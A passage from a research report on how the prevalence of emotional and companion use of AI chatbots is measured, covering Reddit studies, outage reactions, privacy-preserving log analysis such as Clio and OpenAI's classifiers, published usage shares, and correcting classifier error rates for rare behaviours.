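Fabes argues that a random sample would contain even fewer posts about the writer's own bot, because his search terms favoured such posts. He is probably right, although the terms also include "heard", "judged" and "feels like", which could easily appear in a complaint about an update. The cap of 100 also affected the mix of posts. r/CharacterAI has millions of members but supplied 972 posts, only twice as many as r/Paradot. The 45% therefore describes the posts Fabes collected, and he warns against applying his figures to the subreddits as a whole. All three models gave the same answer about whose bot a post concerned for only 60% of posts, so other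 coders might have produced a somewhat different share.

The finding still matters for anyone who calculates a rate from such a community. Suppose 9 of 100 posts mention dependence, and all nine are among the 45 about the writer's own bot. The rate is 9% of all posts but 20% of the posts in which the subject could naturally come up, and neither figure is a share of people.

Fabes also found that sexual content was the main topic in only 73 of the 970 relationship posts, but this is little evidence of how often people use companions for sex. He points out that some subreddits prohibit explicit material and that people may censor themselves in public. Each post also received only one topic, so a post about companionship that mentioned erotic role-play counted as companionship.

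Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026), in *Technically Love*, began with 1,383,641 posts from 60 subreddits, written between 2017 and August 2025, and kept only those in which the writer disclosed a romantic or sexual relationship with an AI. The last of several filters required a first-person phrase such as "my AI partner" within 80 characters of a term for a companion or relationship, and left 3,383 posts. The team used software to sort these by topic and dropped one incoherent group of 91, leaving 3,292.

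Technical issues were the largest group (31%), followed by the platforms' rules and content filters (26%), unwanted behaviour by bots (20%), and users' own behaviour and its consequences, including addiction (17%). Openly affectionate posts made up 6%.

The last figure does not show that few people with AI partners are happy with them, because here too each post had only one topic. One writer in the technical group calls a Replika "my wife", declares love for her, and asks for features that would make her more lifelike. Contented people also have less reason to ask a forum for help, as was true of the Dutch cancer patients when their illness gave them no trouble. The 31% reflects what prompts people with AI partners to write on Reddit.

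The 3,383 posts are 0.24% of the original collection, but this share isn't a rate of AI romance because it depends on how strict the filter was. A looser tier of the same filter identified another 10,540 posts, which would have raised the share to 1.0%. Chang and colleagues chose the strict tier to be sure that the posts were relevant. That is sensible for studying what people with AI partners discuss, but the size of the resulting collection doesn't show how many such people there are.

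They also report that the odds of a post being openly affectionate fell by about 30% each year, while the odds of it concerning a platform's rules rose by about 36%. But the set of communities changed too. The 2017 data consist of seven posts from r/replika, while the 2024 data consist of 948 posts from 15 subreddits. The whole trend could come from newer communities with stricter filters to complain about, without any individual's feelings changing. Since 91% of the users posted only once, the data can't show whether individuals changed, and Chang and colleagues don't claim that they did.

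The results of forum studies depend heavily on which forums researchers sample. In *My Boyfriend is AI*, 36.7% of posts mentioned ChatGPT as the companion and only 1.6% mentioned Replika. In *Technically Love*, 93.6% of the posts came from five subreddits devoted to Replika or Character.AI. The two papers would give opposite answers about which product people most often fall in love with, because Replika's users have a subreddit of their own.

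### How a ranking became a claim about consumers

The forum finding with the widest reach comes from a ranking of generative AI uses by Marc Zao-Sanders, who runs a consultancy and technology company. The Harvard Business Review, a management magazine, published it in 2025. "Therapy and companionship" ranked first, up from second in 2024.

The ranking is based on what people chose to publish. In a later article, *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI* (2025), Zao-Sanders calls his method "social listening" and describes it as collecting what users say on public forums without being asked. *Artificial Intimacy* (2025), a blog post by the academic Punya Mishra, lists the sources as Reddit, Quora and articles from the previous 12 months.

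Commentators soon dropped the qualification. IP CloseUp's *Harvard Business Review Research Finds the Top Use of Gen A.I* (2025) treated the ranking as a finding about what people use the technology for most. Mishra named the sources, then concluded that the data showed a "clear shift" from seeing AI as a technical tool to seeing it as an emotional companion. Such a shift could change forum posts, but so could a change in who posts.

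Zao-Sanders ranked therapy and companionship first, but he reports that they made up only about 4% even of the posts he studied. They led because he divided the data among more than 100 uses, and the ranking depends heavily on how he defined those uses. Coding accounts for 8% of the data, but "generate code" ranked only fifth because the rest of the coding is listed under other entries. At least 20 of the top 100 uses are about writing. If he had combined those, or separated therapy from companionship, a different use might have ranked first.

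Zao-Sanders defends the ranking by comparing it with OpenAI's report on ChatGPT, which put relationships and personal reflection at 1.9% of messages. He thinks the gap of two percentage points is small enough to be explained by differences in method. But his 4% is about twice OpenAI's figure, and he counts posts rather than messages, when one post may describe months of conversation. The closeness of the two figures could be a coincidence and is little evidence that either is accurate for people, as opposed to posts or messages.

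His other defence is better. He argues that, besides the candour anonymity allows, public posts show what people "care enough to write (and rant) about publicly". A company worried about vulnerable users has good reason to read such posts, because a rare use can matter enormously to the people involved. But the posts don't show which uses are most common.

Therapy ranked first again in the 2026 edition. According to Neodata Group's blog post *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026*, that edition drew nearly 13,000 cases from Reddit, LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, so the sample still includes only people who chose to post.

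### Sudden changes in one community

Forums are much better at showing that something has just happened. The number of posts in an hour depends on how many members a forum has, how many of them the event affects, and how readily they write about it. A forum's membership and rules barely change from one hour to the next, so a sudden jump in posts must come mostly from the event.

For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute monitored the Character.AI subreddit, which has about 2.5 million members, over several days that included service outages. Members normally wrote about 33 posts an hour. During one outage they wrote roughly 1,000 an hour, and negative posts spiked. Many people described what the report calls symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety and restlessness. Others wrote about lost sleep or neglected responsibilities, or asked other users for support.

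The surge alone doesn't show dependence. When any popular service goes down, people go online to ask whether it is down for everyone, and users who can't chat have time to post. Comparing the surge with one during an outage of an online game would help separate these ordinary reactions from distress about losing a companion. If gamers also posted 30 times as much as usual, the evidence of emotional dependence would have to come from what people wrote.

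The Institute doesn't publish a count of the posts that described withdrawal. The full report refers to "large numbers" of them, while the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* mentions only "some". The full report says the analysis covered more than two million Reddit users, but that appears to be the size of the community, not the number who posted. Even if a different person had written each of the 1,000 posts in an hour, they would have been 0.04% of the members. The Institute ran a separate survey to estimate how many people use AI for emotional purposes.

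Changes to a chatbot's personality produce similar reactions. After a ruling by Italy's data protection authority in February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play, which set off the grief on Reddit described earlier. Fabes recounts that moderators of the Replika subreddit posted suicide-prevention resources, and that the company began to restore the feature within weeks. Its chief executive later acknowledged that the update had changed the companions' personalities, which confirmed from outside the forum that users were reacting to a real change.

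*My Boyfriend is AI* covers another such episode. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many members of the subreddit used as their companion. About 250 of its posts (16.7%) dealt with updates and loss. One member wrote of losing access for a week that "it felt like my heart was ripped from my chest". Another had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to the old model. These accounts show how severe the reaction could be, but 16.7% is not a steady rate, because the collection ended in the month of the change.

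OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in Fortune, described a user revolt, partly over the newer model's colder personality. Protesters on X used the hashtag #keep4o, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* quotes one who called the model "a vital accessibility aid".

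This time the protest could be compared with usage, because OpenAI (2026) stated that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Nobody could have worked out that share from the protest hashtag, which might have looked much the same at 5%.

A share of 0.1% can still be many people. Zao-Sanders put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million in late 2025, and 0.1% of that is 800,000. The number would be smaller if OpenAI meant 0.1% of its daily users. The share would be higher among people who could choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid for a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

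The 0.1% figure isn't an estimate of emotional reliance on GPT-4o either. OpenAI had heard from subscribers who wanted the model for creative work as well as from those who liked its warmth, so some daily users probably had no emotional tie to it. Some attached users may have opened it only once or twice a week, and others may have given up and moved to the newer model. The usage figure does show how common daily use was, which the protest could not, but the posts are still needed to learn why people wanted the model.

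### A test for using a forum finding

Restating a forum finding with its real denominator helps show whether a claim based on it still follows. Zao-Sanders's ranking, for example, becomes "Of the uses that people described in public posts, 'therapy and companionship' was the largest of more than 100 categories, with about 4% of the cases." This supports the claim that some people care a great deal about using AI for therapy and company, but not the claim that people mostly use AI for this.

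The table applies the same test to the claims that people most often want to make from forum posts.

| Claim | Can forum posts support it? |
|---|---|
| Some people have this experience | Yes, if several accounts look genuine and independent |
| People describe the experience in this way | Yes, for those who post in that community |
| Something has suddenly changed | Yes, if the community, its rules and the method of collection stayed the same; the cause needs outside evidence or a comparison |
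| People discuss this more than they did years ago | Only for posts, and only if the researchers kept to the same communities |
| A certain share of users do this or suffer from it | No, unless an outside source shows how posters differ from other users |
| This is the most common use of chatbots | No |

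## Analysing chat logs without reading them

People who never post about their chatbot still generate telemetry, the usage data that a provider collects as its service runs. Telemetry covers contented and embarrassed users as well as distressed ones. It also includes the total number of conversations, which is needed to calculate rates and is missing from forum data. But the conversations are private, and the emotional ones are among the most private.

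Providers have responded with privacy-preserving analysis, in which software processes the conversations and releases only labels or group totals, so no person reads the conversations. The software is usually another language model, often made by the same company.

### From one conversation to a group total

The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe each stage and publish most of the prompts in *Clio*. The stages are easier to follow with an invented example, in which a woman tells Claude that she missed her sister Joanna's wedding in Leeds and asks how to apologise.

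Anthropic starts by sampling either conversations or Claude's replies at random. Sampling conversations gives each one the same chance of being chosen. Sampling replies, and keeping one per conversation, favours long conversations because they contain more replies. The choice can greatly change the measured rate of emotional use. If 2% of conversations were emotional and contained 20 replies each, while the rest contained five, sampling by reply would make emotional conversations about 7.5% of the sample.

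A language model then answers set questions about each conversation. Some answers are facts, such as the conversation's language. The most important is a summary of at most two sentences, which the model is instructed to write without names, places or other proper nouns. The woman's message might become "The user asked for advice on apologising to a sibling after missing a family event."

Next, Clio groups the summaries by meaning. A program converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts these lists into a preset number of groups. It places one centre point per group, assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps. The algorithm would probably group the apology with other family quarrels.

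A more capable model reads 50 summaries from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and short description that set the group apart, again leaving out private details.

Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts, so one person with hundreds of similar conversations can't fill a group alone. Finally, a model scores each remaining description from 1 (identifies a person or a handful of people) to 5 (entirely general), and Clio removes those that reveal private information. A description that names a small company scores 2. One that narrows the writer down to a few thousand people scores 3, which Anthropic accepts. Analysts see the remaining titles, descriptions and totals, but not the conversations.

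Anthropic estimates that processing 100,000 conversations this way costs about $49, so cost is no obstacle to a provider that wants to know how people use its product.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the system's privacy on 5,000 real conversations. Their scoring model found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. The scoring model had been right about 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, but the team had made the revealing ones by inserting fictional private details into harmless text, and subtler clues might be harder to spot. The summarising and scoring models come from the same family, so they may miss the same kinds of private information, and the team acknowledges that failures at different stages could coincide.

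In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations covering 20 known subjects, Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Human reviewers judged 96% of 200 summaries of real conversations accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some subjects. If a man spends an hour on a spreadsheet and then mentions that he has nobody to talk to, the summary could therefore mention only the spreadsheet.

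### Labels without summaries

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 classifiers for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, OpenAI's first large study of emotional use, carried out with the MIT Media Lab. Each classifier is a prompt that tells a language model to answer only "yes", "no" or "unsure" to one question about a conversation.

The classifiers work in two tiers. Five broad classifiers check a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence on the chatbot. If one gives a positive result, the system runs the narrower classifiers linked to it. If none does, the system skips the narrower classifiers and records "no" for them, which saves much computing because most conversations have little emotional content. Of the 20 narrower classifiers, 12 concern the user, for example whether the user seeks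 comfort or prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions. Six concern the chatbot, for example whether it calls the user "sweetie", and two concern an exchange between the user and the chatbot.

Classifiers can find only what their prompts describe. Clio forms its groups from the conversations themselves, so an analyst may discover a use that nobody had thought to look for. But the size of a Clio group is a poor measure of prevalence, because several groups can describe the same behaviour and Clio leaves out groups below a minimum size, so it misses rare behaviours. If 20 people in a sample were grieving for a retired model, their group might not appear in the results. A fixed label gives a total that doesn't depend on how the groups formed, and Anthropic also used fixed labels when it wanted a percentage.

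OpenAI stored the labels under each user's internal identifier, so it could follow the same person for months. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) did not analyse individual users, which Anthropic says makes emotional dependence difficult to study.

### What each method protects

Privacy can fail when a company employee reads a conversation or when an outsider infers a private fact from published results.

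With Clio, only a small number of authorised staff can access conversations, and other analysts see only descriptions of groups of conversations. These limits depend partly on policy. When Anthropic uses Clio to investigate abuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.

OpenAI's classifiers produce no text that could identify someone, and the study did not store what people had written. The stored labels are still sensitive, because "potentially dependent" beside an account identifier records something that person may never have told anyone. OpenAI says it used the identifiers only to link labels with survey answers.

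Neither design comes with a mathematical guarantee. The best-known guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect what gets published. A procedure *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of possible results *S*,

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) in *S*)

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including a particular person makes any result at most about 11% more likely. Someone who sees the result therefore learns very little about whether that person is in the data, no matter how much else they know about the person.

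The usual way to achieve this for a total is to add random noise before publishing it. If each person contributes at most one conversation and ε is 0.1, the standard method changes the total by an average of 10 conversations, up or down. For a total of 2,900 emotional conversations out of 100,000, that is an error of 0.01 percentage points. For a group of 12 people, the same error makes the total useless, which is intended.

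If one person can contribute up to 20 conversations, protecting that person requires 20 times as much noise as protecting a single conversation, which in the same example means an average error of 0.2 points. Analysts can avoid this by counting only one conversation per person, but then they lose the repetition that distinguishes reliance from occasional use.

OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* describes this kind of protection for Signals, the company's regular release of statistics on ChatGPT use. Before a classifier labels the messages, software removes identifying details and separates the messages from users' accounts. OpenAI also adds noise to the published totals. The document doesn't give the value of ε, so readers can't tell how strong the privacy guarantee is.

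Clio does not use differential privacy because it publishes descriptions in ordinary language, and there is no simple way to add noise to a sentence. *Urania* (2025) instead has a language model pick keywords from each conversation. It then uses differentially private methods to group the conversations, decide which keywords are common enough to release, and publish how often they occur. This privacy guarantee holds even if the language model makes mistakes, whereas Clio's privacy depends on its models following instructions.

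*CLIOPATRA* (2026) demonstrates that an attacker can extract private information from Clio-style summaries. But a single percentage based on millions of conversations reveals almost nothing about any one person. For someone who only wants to measure emotional use, the formal privacy guarantee matters most when results are broken down into small groups, such as teenagers in one region.

### Emotional conversations with Claude

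Anthropic's study of emotional use covers 4,459,238 conversations held on its Free and Pro plans between 6 and 18 April 2025. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) gives the prompts and checks.

A classifier first removed conversations whose main purpose was to produce content, such as adverts, translations or short stories. In trials, many apparently emotional conversations had turned out to be requests for content, such as an advert for a coaching business. A second classifier then assigned each remaining conversation to "other" or to one or more of six categories: interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, romantic roleplay and sexual roleplay. Anthropic kept roleplay conversations only if the user had sent at least four messages.

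This left 131,484 affective conversations, or 2.9% of the total. Most involved interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. Anthropic trains Claude to discourage romantic or sexual roleplay, so the last figure reflects the product as much as its users.

The 2.9% figure is close to emotional use as defined here, since it includes personal advice as well as comfort and company. Using it as the share of people who treat Claude as a companion would overstate that share at least sixfold, even before allowing for the fact that it counts conversations rather than people.

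To check whether its categories were too narrow, Anthropic took 116,015 conversations that were not content creation and asked separately whether each was emotionally significant to the user. Of those that were, 86% also fell into one of the six categories. The rest often involved medical questions, dreams or poetry, which Anthropic had excluded on purpose. Including all the rest would raise the 2.9% to at most about 3.4%, so the exact boundary of the categories makes little difference to the estimate.

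The classifier's accuracy is a more serious uncertainty. On 100 conversations that users had volunteered, for instance by submitting feedback, it agreed with human reviewers on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. Because the behaviour is so rare, mistakes at that rate could greatly distort the estimate of how common it is.

Anthropic also reports that no category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample, and concludes that a few heavy users did not drive the results. That is a fair conclusion about the sample, but the average shows little about how often people return. If everyone who used Claude emotionally had ten such conversations in the 13 days, and the sample included one conversation in 50, most of these people would not appear in the sample at all. Those who did would appear about 1.09 times on average. Anthropic cautions that the finding does not mean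 heavy users don't exist.

### Emotional messages on ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), a team that included OpenAI staff and academic economists, classified a representative sample of the messages that people sent to the consumer version of ChatGPT from May 2024 onwards in *How People Use ChatGPT*. The sample consisted of 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. "Relationships and personal reflection" accounted for 1.9% of messages. A United Nations University article, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, puts games and role-play at another 0.4%. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but most of these were practical.

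David Deming, one of the economists, contrasts the 1.9% with the forum-based ranking that put therapy and companionship first. In *ChatGPT really does offer mundane*, he writes that the ranking's claim is "not true at all in our data". He is right about what people most often do with ChatGPT, because his sample includes people who use it for recipes and emails and would never post about it.

We can't tell from his data how many people use ChatGPT emotionally. *What ChatGPT Users Want* reports 700 million weekly users, and UNU gives a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day, which comes to about 25 messages per user a week. If 1.9% of those are emotional, users send roughly one emotional message a week for every two users. Nearly half of users could be sending one each, or one user in 40 could be sending 19.

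The category may also miss some emotional use. A question about how to sleep after a break-up could count as practical guidance, the largest category at about 29%.

In an independent study, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the conversation histories of 625 American ChatGPT users recruited for an experiment in giving up AI assistants. Relationships or personal reflection made up 3.2% of the conversations, compared with OpenAI's figure of 1.9% of messages. The participants were not typical users, since they used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to stop for $40 a week. Even so, the two figures are of the same order, so OpenAI's is unlikely to be badly wrong for the kind of use it covers.

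We can learn little about people from a share of conversations. Only 20.2% of the same participants said they had never used AI for social purposes, so about four in five had done so at some point.

OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers messages from July 2024 to September 2026 on plans that individuals manage themselves. OpenAI has changed its sampling since the 2025 study. The study picked messages from within a uniform sample of conversations, which gave long and short conversations similar weight. Signals samples messages directly, so long conversations count for more. A difference between the two in the share of emotional messages could therefore come entirely from the change in sampling.

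Signals also reports how many messages are "expressing", meaning that the user voices views or feelings without wanting information or action. This does not measure emotional use, because a lonely man who asks ChatGPT for advice about making friends is counted as asking, while a football fan who complains about the referee is counted as expressing.

### Where the emotional conversations concentrate

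An average over all conversations can hide a small group with very different habits, so Phang and colleagues looked for such a group among people who talked to ChatGPT aloud through its Advanced Voice Mode. Every day from late 2024, they identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages and added anyone new to a list of "power users". They followed everyone on the list and compared them with randomly chosen users of the same feature. They ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million conversations.

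The most detailed results come from about 6,000 power users who held over 80% of their conversations in English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered the label rarely or never, often in less than 1% of their conversations. The labels appeared regularly among the top tenth of users, and in more than half of all conversations for a few.

That top tenth is about 600 people from a group that OpenAI had selected for heavy use, so they do not represent a tenth of ChatGPT's users. The team also ranked people separately for each cue, which means the people who most often sought support may not be the ones ChatGPT most often called by a pet name.

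Voice users also differ from other users. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers flagged voice conversations between three and ten times as often as text ones. Phang and colleagues suggest that people who want emotional contact may choose voice, since their controlled trial with MIT found no clear sign that voice itself produced more emotional cues. Whatever the cause, rates from the voice study would be too high for ChatGPT as a whole. They also can't confirm Anthropic's 2.9%, because the OpenAI study gives a separate rate for each cue and no overall share, though Anthropic describes the two results as consistent.

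The team linked conversations to users, so they could look for change over time. For each power user with at least 14 days of activity, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations that triggered each label. Most lines were flat or sloped downwards, and a small minority rose.

This is weak evidence that emotional use usually fades. People joined the list on a day when they had talked to ChatGPT exceptionally often. If they were also unusually emotional that day, their later conversations would tend to seem less emotional even if their habits had not changed. The data also lack the early weeks of their use, because the team began following them only once they were heavy users.

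### The weekly share of attached users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI calls this "emotional reliance", but defines it more narrowly than this report does, as exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. That is closer to emotional dependence. A nurse who talks to a chatbot after every shift and still sees his friends should not count under OpenAI's definition.

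ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. At 25 messages per user a week, the two percentages work out to about five flagged messages per flagged user. Someone who confides in ChatGPT every night but doesn't express an exclusive attachment might send no flagged messages.

The estimate is rough. OpenAI warns that the figure may change materially as its methods improve, and that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones. It also explains that catching a useful share of rare cases means accepting some false alarms, but does not say how many. The weekly figure does not show whether the same 1.2 million people are counted every week or different people are.

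The table lists the published shares. Each share is based on a different combination of behaviour and unit, so differences between rows are not disagreements.

| Source | What it counted | Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude conversations, April 2025 | Personal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or roleplay | 2.9% |
| Anthropic | The same conversations | Companionship or roleplay | Under 0.5% |
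| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages, 2024–25 | Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Conversations of 625 American ChatGPT users | Relationships or personal reflection | 3.2% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT users active in a week, 2025 | Possible heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT messages, 2025 | Possible heightened attachment | 0.03% |

### What the logs leave out

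A provider sees only the chats on its own service, so someone who uses ChatGPT for work and confides in Replika looks to OpenAI like a purely practical user. Anthropic warns that platforms built for companionship or roleplay may show very different patterns, and the use that most worries people may be concentrated there. Adding up figures from several providers would not give a count of people, because nobody can tell which accounts on different services belong to the same person.

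Each provider also leaves out part of its traffic. Anthropic's study excludes business accounts and everyone who reaches Claude through its programming interface, which other companies use to build their own apps, so conversations in a companion app built on Claude would not be counted in the 2.9%. OpenAI's Signals excludes users who say they are under 18, users who have opted out of having their messages used to train models, deleted conversations, and deactivated or banned accounts.

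Some of these exclusions probably lower the figure for emotional use. People have more reason to delete a conversation about an affair than a request for a soup recipe, and someone who closes her account because she can't control her use disappears from the data. But if the missing messages were 20% of the total and three times as likely to be emotional as the rest, the figure would rise only from 1.9% to about 2.7%.

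Language is another gap, since Phang and colleagues analysed only conversations in English. Clio sorted artificial conversations by subject with at least 92% accuracy in all 15 languages that Tamkin and colleagues tested, but recognising loneliness is harder than sorting subjects in a language where people express it indirectly. The software also analyses only words. Anthropic's classifiers ignored attached files, and OpenAI's used transcripts of voice conversations, which do not record that a speaker was crying.

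Signs of dependence are particularly hard to detect in chat logs. Users can't type anything into a chatbot during an outage, so the log doesn't record their distress at the time. OpenAI has a classifier for distress about unavailability, but it can detect that distress only if the user mentions it later. The surge of posts on the Character.AI forum showed distress that the company's own conversation logs could not capture. Lost sleep and neglected friends also appear in the logs only if the user mentions them.

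Even ordinary use may affect people in ways that a classifier searching for emotional language would miss. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, 84.4% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Yet those who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for a day, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and reported more contact with other people.

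### The provider's interest, and who can check

Every share in the table except the one from Zhao and colleagues comes from a company that sells the chatbot it studied. Such a company has an interest in emotional dependence looking rare. It can serve that interest without falsifying anything, because it decides what to study, how to define the behaviour, which unit to report and when to publish.

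Deciding what to study may matter most. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, OpenAI had never examined its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before its research with MIT, which began about two years after the chatbot's launch. Until then, OpenAI had no figure to publish, even though it had the best data.

How the companies present their figures also matters. OpenAI released the 0.15% figure while announcing model improvements that it said had cut undesirable responses in this area by about 80%. It used its own definitions to measure both the problem and the improvement. Anthropic described affective conversations as "relatively rare", which is true as a share of conversations but doesn't show how many of its users have them.

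Companies do sometimes publish findings that could hurt them. Phang and colleagues reported that the heaviest users showed more signs of dependence and socialised less, which reflects badly on a company that gains from heavy use. Tamkin and colleagues note that competition discourages providers from releasing usage data, because rivals can learn from it, but Anthropic published its figures anyway. The more likely danger is that companies never study inconvenient questions, which readers cannot detect from the published studies.

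Outsiders can partly check the classifiers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published their prompts for detecting emotional use, so anyone can run them on conversations that people have agreed to share. One source is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations, which OpenAI used to compare its Signals labels with human judgments. But running the prompts on WildChat can't reproduce the percentage of emotional use that a provider reports, because WildChat's users want different things from the provider's users. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, a large share of the requests were for image-generator prompts, which was not typical of Claude.

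Checking the sample is much harder, because outsiders can download the Signals totals but can't draw a new sample from OpenAI's logs or see what the exclusions removed. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement doesn't include the prompts behind the 0.15% or their error rates. Anthropic withholds the number of groups that Clio forms, because people running networks of fake accounts could use that number to work out how much activity would escape notice.

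Academic co-authors provide some scrutiny, but OpenAI's rules did not let the researchers on its usage study read the messages either. The privacy protections that make the research acceptable also make it harder to verify.

Independent researchers can obtain chat logs without the provider's help by asking users for their own histories, as Zhao and colleagues did. They know who is in the sample and can ask those people questions, but they have hundreds of participants rather than millions. If 0.15% of users have the attachment that OpenAI describes, a sample of 625 typical users would contain about one such person on average.

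A regulator with the power to demand records could specify the sample, supply its own prompt, and have the provider run the analysis under supervision and release only totals with random noise added, all without reading anyone's conversations. It could also mix in test conversations with known answers to check that the software worked as described. The audit would have to happen before the provider deleted the conversations under its retention rules. It would also give a government a way to reach people's private conversations. Government access to data was one of the issues that civil society groups discussed with Anthropic while it was developing Clio.

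## Checking automated labels when the behaviour is rare

Nearly all the percentages that providers publish come from labels that a language model attached to conversations. The model can get most of those labels right and still produce an inaccurate percentage. If 2,000 of 100,000 conversations are emotional, a classifier that catches 85% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 1,700 emotional conversations and 1,960 others. Its labels are right 97.7% of the time, but it puts the emotional share at 3.7% instead of 2%, and more than half of the conversations it flags aren't emotional.

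Overall accuracy is almost no guide here. A program that labelled every conversation "not emotional" would be right 98% of the time.

### Two error rates and a correction

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier catches, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. The classifier above has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%, so its false alarm rate is 2%. The share of conversations it flags is the sum of its correct flags and its false alarms:

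observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The table applies the formula to an observed share of 2.9%, with sensitivity fixed at 85%. The 2.9% is Anthropic's figure for Claude, but the error rates are invented, so the results illustrate the formula and do not correct Anthropic's study.

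| Specificity | True share if 2.9% is observed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.4% |
| 99.5% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 2.3% |
| 98% | 1.1% |
| 97.1% | 0% |

If specificity is 98% rather than 99%, the estimated true share halves. Sensitivity matters much less. At 99% specificity, a sensitivity of 70% rather than 85% raises the estimate only from 2.3% to 2.8%.

The last row also gives a lower limit on specificity. If a classifier flags 2.9% of a set of conversations, its specificity on that set must be at least 97.1%, unless it is worse than guessing, because at 97.1% false alarms alone would account for every flag.

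False alarms matter so much because they come from ordinary conversations, which far outnumber the emotional ones where misses occur. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles the same problem when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views are violations, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest's rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. For a measured share of 2.9%, the correction is needed unless specificity is above 99.7%.

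The estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show possible heightened attachment each week is far more vulnerable to false alarms. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If the company wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users without heightened attachment each week, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%.

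The formula can't correct an estimate like that unless the specificity is known almost exactly. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 ordinary users and find one false alarm. The actual false alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.003% to 0.56%, and the upper end is more than three times the share being corrected. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy, concludes that at a prevalence near one in 1,000 the corrected count "becomes meaningless" unless specificity is nearly perfect. It therefore applies the correction only to the reports that a first search picked out, 78% of which were real cases. A chatbot provider could do the same, but it would still have to estimate how many cases the first search missed.

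The correction works well for more common behaviour. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) had a language model read 2,977 British police incident logs, and the model found signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of them. Adjusting for the errors that human reviewers found lowered the estimate to 22.9%, with a 95% interval of 19.4% to 26.7%, which excludes the raw figure.

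A classifier can have good overall accuracy and still be unreliable on one label. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected full chat histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for *How People Use ChatGPT*, which has the same title as the study by Chatterji and colleagues. They used a model with OpenAI's published prompt to sort conversations into asking, doing and expressing. One of the researchers then labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with the model on 81%. But for "expressing", the label nearest to emotional use, sensitivity was 78% and precision, the share of flagged conversations that were flagged correctly, was only 35%.

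Multiplying the observed share by precision and dividing by sensitivity also gives the true share. If a fifth of conversations carry the "expressing" label, as in the most recent months of this study, these error rates imply a true share of about 9%. The validation sample is too small for that to be more than a rough guide, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sensibly treat the raw share as an upper bound. They attribute most of the false alarms to conversations in which people disclosed something personal while asking for practical help, which human annotators labelled by the request.

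### How errors build up in long chats

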